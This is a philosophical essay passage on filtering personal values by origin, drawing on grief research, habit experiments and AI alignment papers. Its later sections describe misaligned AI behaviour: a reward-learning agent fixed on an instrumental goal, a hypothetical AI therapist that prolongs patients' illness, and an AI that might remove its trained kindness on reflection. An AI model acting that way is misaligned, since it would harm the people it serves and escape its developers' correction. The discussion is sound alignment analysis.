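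The !Kung may also not represent ancestral hunter-gatherers well. They are one people, their way of life had changed a good deal before anyone counted their births and deaths, and other hunter-gatherers may have had different curves. The study is still evidence, because Crawford and his colleagues could have found that people expect most grief for newborns or for thirty-year-olds. But it gives much better support to the modest claim that grief varies with age roughly as selection would lead us to expect than to the claim of a precise match with ancestral conditions, which Yudkowsky's argument against a hidden motive depends on.

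### Parents who had lost a child

In *When a Child Dies*, Littlefield and Rushton (1986) studied people who were actually bereaved. They tested predictions from evolutionary theory against 263 bereaved parents' ratings of their own grief and that of their immediate families. Several of the predictions were correct. Mothers grieved more than fathers, and parents grieved more for healthy children than for unhealthy ones and more for sons than for daughters.

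Grief was strongest for healthy sons and about equal for healthy daughters, unhealthy daughters and unhealthy sons. Healthy sons alone raised the average both for healthy children and for boys, so the results for health and sex are a single finding. This pattern might have evolved because a healthy son could have had more children than anyone else in the family. But some of these families may also have valued sons more because their culture did, or had particular hopes for a healthy boy.

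The results for grandparents are more striking. A mother can be sure that a child is hers, but a father can't be quite so sure. A mother's mother is therefore certain of both links to her grandchild, a father's father is uncertain of both, and the other two grandparents are uncertain of one each. Grief followed the same order, with mothers' mothers grieving most, fathers' fathers least, and the other two in between. But mothers' mothers may have grieved more because they had looked after the children more. The ratings also came from the parents, and a woman may know more about her own mother's grief than about her father-in-law's.

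In Segal and Bouchard (1993), *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, surviving identical twins reported more grief for their twin than fraternal twins did. Identical twins share practically all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary, so a theory based on kinship predicts this difference. But identical twins may also grieve more because they were closer companions. Some twins are wrong about which kind they are, and they could provide a recomputation test. If identical twins who believed they were fraternal grieved as much as other identical twins, their grief wouldn't depend on a belief about shared genes, although it might still depend on companionship.

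Research on bereavement also supports the idea that grief rises during childhood. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, the psychologist John Archer found in 1999 that grief increased with the child's age up to seventeen and then declined. Archer's explanation was that a young mother has a better chance of having another child, so the loss is greater for an older mother. The textbook adds that mothers have had longer to bond with older children. Comparing mothers of different ages who had each lost a five-year-old might help to separate these explanations, because they would all have had the same time to bond with their child.

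Grief may have no evolutionary function. Reynolds, Boutwell and colleagues (2020), in *Child mortality and parental grief*, point out that many ancestral parents must have lost children, and that prolonged grief probably harmed their fitness. A mother who can't eat or work for months is less able to look after her other children. Grief could be a harmful side effect of an attachment that was useful while the child was alive. In that case the love would still be an evolved end, and the grief would be evidence of its strength.

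None of these studies could identify a former means. Allport's reluctant mother, who at first looked after her baby out of fear of the neighbours, would have given the same sort of answers as a mother who adored hers from the first day.

### Taking away the reward

Psychologists can watch an animal learn a means from the start. In an outcome devaluation experiment, they train an animal to do something for a food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal keeps working. For example, a rat might learn to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then take it away from the lever, let it eat pellets, and inject it with lithium chloride to make it feel sick, repeating this if necessary until it refuses the pellets. Finally, they return it to the lever and count the presses.

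The lever delivers nothing during this last stage. If pellets still came, the rat might stop pressing because it learned on the spot that pressing now led to something nasty. Without them, a rat that presses much less than before has recomputed the value of pressing from two things it already knew, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets are horrible.

In a classic experiment reported in 1982, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then paired the pellets with sickness. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training now pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked the pellets. With enough practice, the action had apparently stopped depending on the value of its outcome. This looks like a simple case of Allport's functional autonomy, and anyone who wanted to show that repetition turns means into ends might hope to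 find the same effect in people.

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty seemed to find that longer training makes people more likely to keep working for a reward they no longer want. People pressed buttons to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those who had trained for three days did not. However, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018), described five experiments in which longer training did not have this effect.

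These failures show that simple repetition does not dependably make people carry on after the reward has lost its appeal. This fits with the clerk who could process coupons for thirty years and never miss the work. But the failures don't show that people have no habits. Someone who has driven the same way to work for ten years has practised far more than anyone in a laboratory, and volunteers who know they are in an experiment probably pay more attention than commuters do.

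Even if the experiments had succeeded, they would have produced habits like those of Allport's rats, and a habit need not be a desire. A desire can lead someone to do new things to get what they want, whereas a habit mostly leads them to repeat an action in the same surroundings. Suppose a man gives up sugar in his tea but still reaches for the bowl every morning. If his wife moves the bowl, he notices his mistake and drinks his tea without looking for the sugar. If he wanted it, he would search the cupboards or go out and buy some.

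So a rat that keeps pressing the old lever might not want anything from it. The rats that learned to press a new lever for a light that had once accompanied food are closer to having a desire, because they learned a new action to get the light, at least until it lost its appeal. To show that a lever had itself become an end, researchers would need a rat that learned to open a door or climb a ramp just to reach the lever, after the pellets had become disgusting to it.

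Outcome devaluation has an advantage over the grief studies because it can be repeated over time. If a student stops going to the piano when her father is away, and ten years later plays every evening in an empty house, someone who observed both has good evidence that her playing is a former means. The early observation is essential because observing only the adult could show that she plays for its own sake, but not that she ever played for anything else.

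### Testing one person

Nearly everyone who wants to sort out their own values is in the adult pianist's position. Suppose a man of eighty grew up during wartime rationing and keeps a year's supply of tinned food at home. He says he just likes a full larder. He might be afraid of another shortage, or he might once have stored food for safety and come to like having it, or people in general might inherit a liking for stored food.

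He can find out a lot about the first possibility. If he loses interest in the tins after a year of thinking about the supermarket down the road, he probably wanted them for safety. It would also help to see what he does when the larder is locked. If he only wanders towards it after breakfast, it may be a habit, but if he starts filling the garage, he wants the tins.

Suppose he does want the tins, and nothing he learns about shortages changes that. Research on groups could show how common such a liking is, and whether it appears in people who have never been short of food. But an average across hundreds of people wouldn't show where his own liking came from. Even if selection favoured a liking for stored food, he could still have started storing tins on purpose.

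His sister, who was born after rationing ended, never keeps more than a few days' food. This makes it more likely that his childhood contributed to his habit of keeping a full larder, but not that he ever planned for a shortage. He may have come to love full shelves because his mother was cheerful when there was food in the house. If he found a diary from his first year of marriage in which he worked out how many tins they would need if rationing came back, that would be better evidence of whether his larder was once a means than any experiment he could do now.

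## What each filter would keep and remove

Suppose Ruth, an architect in her fifties with a grown son, has kept a truthful diary since she was six, so she can look up how her values began. She wants six things for their own sake: her son's welfare, money, honesty, status, finding things out, and her work. She wonders whether the diary gives her a reason to drop any of them.

She has loved her son since he was born. As a child she took clocks apart just to see what was inside. She first told the truth because her father punished lies, but now she would be ashamed to lie even if nobody could find out. At eighteen she chose architecture because she wanted a career she could care about. She then sought the respect of other architects because it brought her commissions, and now she wants it even from those who will never send her any. When her son was small, she saved for a flat where he could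 have his own room. She bought it long ago and has a good pension, but she still loves to see her savings grow.

| Ruth's value | Filter on evolved ends | Filter on former means | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of her son | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Curiosity | Goes | Stays | Goes |
| Status | Probably goes | Probably goes | Almost certainly goes |
| Honesty | Unclear | Goes | Goes |
| Money | Stays | Goes | Goes |
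| Career | Stays | Unclear | Unclear |

Strictly speaking, her wish for status isn't an evolved end if she once held it as a means. But the reason for filtering out evolved ends is that they exist because they spread genes, and that applies to her wish too if selection favoured a desire for social standing. It would be odd to keep the wish because she had also found it useful. The filter on former means probably also removes it, though the diary records only the reasons she gave herself, and she may have wanted respect all along.

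Honesty is harder to classify. If Robert Frank is right, selection may have favoured people who are ashamed to cheat. But perhaps it favoured only a general tendency to feel ashamed of whatever one's family condemns, and she is ashamed of lying because her father condemned it. In that case her honesty has no more of an evolutionary function than the miser's love of money, which also depends on an evolved capacity to learn.

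Ruth's career raises the same problem as that of Schmidtz's surgeon, Kate. If Ruth cared about architecture for itself as soon as she chose it, it was never a means, so the filter on former means keeps it. If she spent her first years drawing car parks for the salary and came to love the work later, the filter removes it.

### What the filters leave behind

Much of this pattern would recur with other people. This claim rests on the definitions and one assumption about childhood, not on findings from any study.

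Any chain of means has to end in something the person wants for itself. The assumption is that a small child's ends are mostly things that selection presumably favoured, such as food, comfort and company. If so, many former means began as means to evolved ends, but some began as means to other ends. The boy who loved his grandfather's coins might learn to polish metal to keep them bright, and end up loving metalwork for its own sake.

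Now apply the filter on evolved ends to Ruth. She stops caring about her son but keeps the love of money that began with saving for his room. Her derived desires that depended on him lapse too, so she no longer wants to drive him to hospital when he is ill. Her love of money doesn't lapse, because it no longer depends on anything. The filter therefore takes away the means that still served her son, along with her love for him, and leaves the one that had stopped serving him. (Stanovich would not recommend this, since he objects only to desires that conflict with a person's interests.)

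The filter on former means does much better, because it leaves Ruth her curiosity and her love for her son. But suppose she has a brother who values honesty exactly as much as she does, and who was a truthful child whom nobody ever had to punish for lying. The filter would remove her honesty and keep his. Anyone who defends this has to explain why a value is better for having come from selection or luck than from a person's own plans. It isn't enough to say, as the lapsed-reason argument does, that Ruth's original reason for honesty is gone, because her brother never had such a reason.

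One defence of privileging evolved ends is that they are widely shared, so people who kept only those would understand each other better. But they might also fight more, since a widely shared desire for status sets people against each other. And if good effects are the reason to keep shared values, they are also a reason to keep honesty, whatever its history.

Applying both filters leaves Ruth with at most her work and perhaps a few things she likes by accident. Her fondness for a tune from her childhood home would survive, because it never helped her ancestors reproduce and she never used it as a means to anything else. It is hard to see why reflection should keep her fondness for the tune and remove her attachment to the child.

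She might also lose her reason for filtering. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that people abandon an old rule only when a higher one justifies it, and that any standard for improving human values must already be present in human brains. He is writing about the distant future, but the point also applies to one person. Ruth began reading her diary because she was curious about herself and wanted to be honest about what she found. Using both filters would remove both motives, and she might then not care whether the filtering had been a mistake.

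### Taking a means for an end

Without a diary, an adviser would have to work from what Ruth does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this can go wrong when the adviser is an AI. Alice's assistant learns what she likes by watching her choices, and it sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. The assistant can't tell which from that choice alone. If she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

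The question is whether vegetables are a means for Alice now, not whether they used to be. We have to answer it before filtering values by origin, because evolved ends and former means are both things a person now wants for their own sake.

A common way to train AI systems on human preferences is to show people pairs of short sequences of events and assume that they choose the sequence containing more of what they want. But people also care about what a sequence will lead to, so the method wrongly treats a promising situation as good in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a simple case, with unlimited data and comparisons of single steps, the method learns only how promising each situation is.

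They then ask how much harm a small error of this kind could do. Their example has three states. In the common state, nothing good or bad happens. At each step, an agent that tries to leave it has a small chance, ε, of reaching the instrumental goal. Each step spent there is worth −1 to the human. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which is worth a large amount, M. After one step at the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

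Suppose, for illustration, that ε is 1/50 and M is 20. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, then one at each goal. A round takes 52 steps and brings −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.37 per step. In general, the best possible average is

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

Now suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that it scores the instrumental goal at M/20, which here is +1 instead of −1.

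| Average per step (ε = 1/50, M = 20) | By the agent's reward function | By what the human wants |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves on | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

The agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever. The human then gets −1 per step, the worst possible average, even though the error was small compared with the terminal goal's value of 20.

The same error would be harmless if the terminal goal were easier to reach. With ε at 1/10, a round takes 12 steps and scores 21 by the agent's reward function, or 1.75 per step, so the agent keeps moving. The error misleads the agent only if ε is below 1/19, when a round takes more than 21 steps. It is therefore dangerous when the terminal goal can't be reached often but a means to it can be repeated at will.

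Something like this happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the function rewarded being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might first ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then build up from there. If the AI had learned to value the one-minute successes for their own sake, it might keep producing them and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming. They admit that a company would probably notice and fix this, though another intermediate goal might then cause the same problem. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real cases.

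Choices can do better than this if the assistant interprets them differently. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a sequence of events by adding up what the person wants within it and then adding her estimate of how well things will go from where it ends:

score = r(first step) + … + r(last step) + V(final state)

Here r stands for what a person wants for itself, and V for her estimate of the future, which may be mistaken. A chess player might usually choose sequences of moves in which she captures the queen. In the model, V can account for this, because she thinks capturing the queen will help her win, so r need only contain winning. The paper proves that, if her choices fit certain assumptions, any r and V that account for all her choices between such sequences will have the right r.

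This may be because, in the formula, V is the same for any two sequences that end in the same state, so a choice between them depends only on what happens along the way. The assistant could offer Alice two weekly menus, one with ice cream and one with vegetables, that she believes would leave her equally healthy. If she picks the ice cream, vegetables were a means. By offering the right choices, the assistant can therefore tell her present means from her present ends, if it has the right model of how she chooses.

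Ruth could make the mistake about herself. If she were saving only for a long journey with her son, but wrongly decided that she loved saving for its own sake, she might keep saving until he was too busy to go. But this doesn't support a filter on former means, because the miser's ends have changed. In the three-state example, the human's real ends never change, and the agent serves them badly. Staying with his money is a disaster for the miser by the standard he held at twenty-five, but we can't assume that standard still counts, because that is the question the example was supposed to help answer.

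### Losing a real end

The opposite error is to delete something a person wants for its own sake after mistaking it for only a means. This could easily happen to boredom. Because it makes people try new things, someone might call it a tool for exploring and suggest replacing it with a schedule. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays the single best experience it finds until the end of time. His *In Praise of Boredom* lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness as things we could not lose, even one at a time, without losing most of what could be good about the future.

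In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study such omissions mathematically. One of their examples is a website whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so more of one leaves less room for the others. A balanced site could have 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no amount can fall below zero, an agent that cares equally about revenue and engagement but about nothing else would end up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

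The loss is larger if the neglected things can fall further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can exceed any limit if, roughly, gains in some things can't make up for unlimited losses in others. So if Ruth deleted one of her six values, she could lose more than a sixth of what she cares about. If she dropped honesty, she would start to sacrifice whatever it had protected for the sake of her other values. She would gain a little status from each exaggeration and a little money from each hidden defect, and her remaining values would give her no reason to stop.

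A milder filter might keep every value but give some of them less weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be unsafe too. In its example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. If it weighs the two wrongly, it may serve as many meals as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely. The paper proves that catastrophic weightings exist, but doesn't show that they are likely.

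All these agents pursue their goals as far as they can, but Ruth doesn't. She gets tired, her friends complain, and most of her exaggerations would have no effect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that the risk of catastrophe from a badly specified goal comes from great competence. The mathematics therefore applies more to a powerful AI acting for Ruth than to Ruth.

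For a person, the more important difference between the two errors may be how easily she could correct them. If Ruth wrongly keeps her love of money, her son can still tell her that she has become mean, and she will still care what he thinks. But she may never want her love for her son back if she wrongly deletes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that their agent can still be useful if the human regularly changes the agent's goals. That works only while the human still has the values that the agent lacks. Ruth therefore has a reason to make changes slowly and to keep, until late in the process, the values she would need to notice a mistake.

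### Would a reflecting AI keep its kindness?

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, thinks an AI could easily delete an end of this kind on purpose. He supposes that people are kind because kindness helped their ancestors, presumably by making alliances easier to form. If developers rewarded an AI for behaving kindly, it might acquire some kindness of its own. But once it could examine and change itself, it might conclude that bargaining and game theory served the same purpose, and replace its kindness with those.

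*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the book's online supplement, makes a similar argument about curiosity. Curiosity is a rough substitute for calculating how much a piece of information is worth. An AI that could do the calculation might remove the impulse, unless it had become fond of being curious. People did become fond of their curiosity, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this was inevitable. They mention someone who drives to the same grocery shop a hundred times, then moves to another city and misses the drive. Human brains seem to mix means and ends in this way, and an AI might mix them differently or hardly at all.

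The phrase "the same work" leaves open whose purpose the work serves. Human kindness had an evolutionary function, but it wasn't anyone's means, so people who value it for itself haven't mistaken a means for an end. An AI's developers do have purposes, and its kind behaviour may be a means to them. The AI itself might also be kind only because kindness gets it high scores or useful partners, without ever having cared about people for their own sake. Kindness is then the AI's own means, and replacing it with something more efficient is sensible, like switching from tea to coffee for the caffeine.

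But suppose the AI does care about people for their own sake, either because training shaped it that way or because what began as a strategy became an end. Bargaining may still secure allies, but the AI wants people to do well, including those who would be useless as allies. It would have as much reason to keep its kindness as Ruth has to keep her love for her son.

This follows from an argument in the supplement itself, which describes an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When this AI reflects, it sees that having the goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it keeps the goal. An AI with a settled wish for people to do well should keep that wish for the same reason. Soares's prediction is therefore most plausible for an AI with a weaker kindness, such as an impulse that operates only when it can see a smiling person. That AI might notice the inconsistency and extend its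 kindness to people it can't see, or it might drop the impulse. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, makes the general point that an AI will fix whatever it regards as a flaw.

This is a good reason to doubt that a little kindness trained in by developers would survive. It is a weaker reason to be confident that the kindness would disappear, because it doesn't establish how firmly a trained AI would hold the value or how it would resolve such conflicts. We can't settle this by looking at people either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that wiser people may tend to resolve their inner conflicts in favour of kindness, but they regard this as a fact about some humans, not about minds in general.

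Because of the same gap, we can't turn the prediction into advice. Soares is describing what a strange mind might do by its own standards, and he thinks the result would be terrible. According to the supplement, people reflect using the preferences they already have, and most kind people would rather stay kind.

Suppose Ruth brings soup every week to an old man downstairs who is too ill to do anything for her in return and has no family to hear about it. She reads that kindness evolved because it won people allies. If she replaced her kindness with a good understanding of game theory, she would keep her clients and most of her friends, but she would stop bringing him soup.
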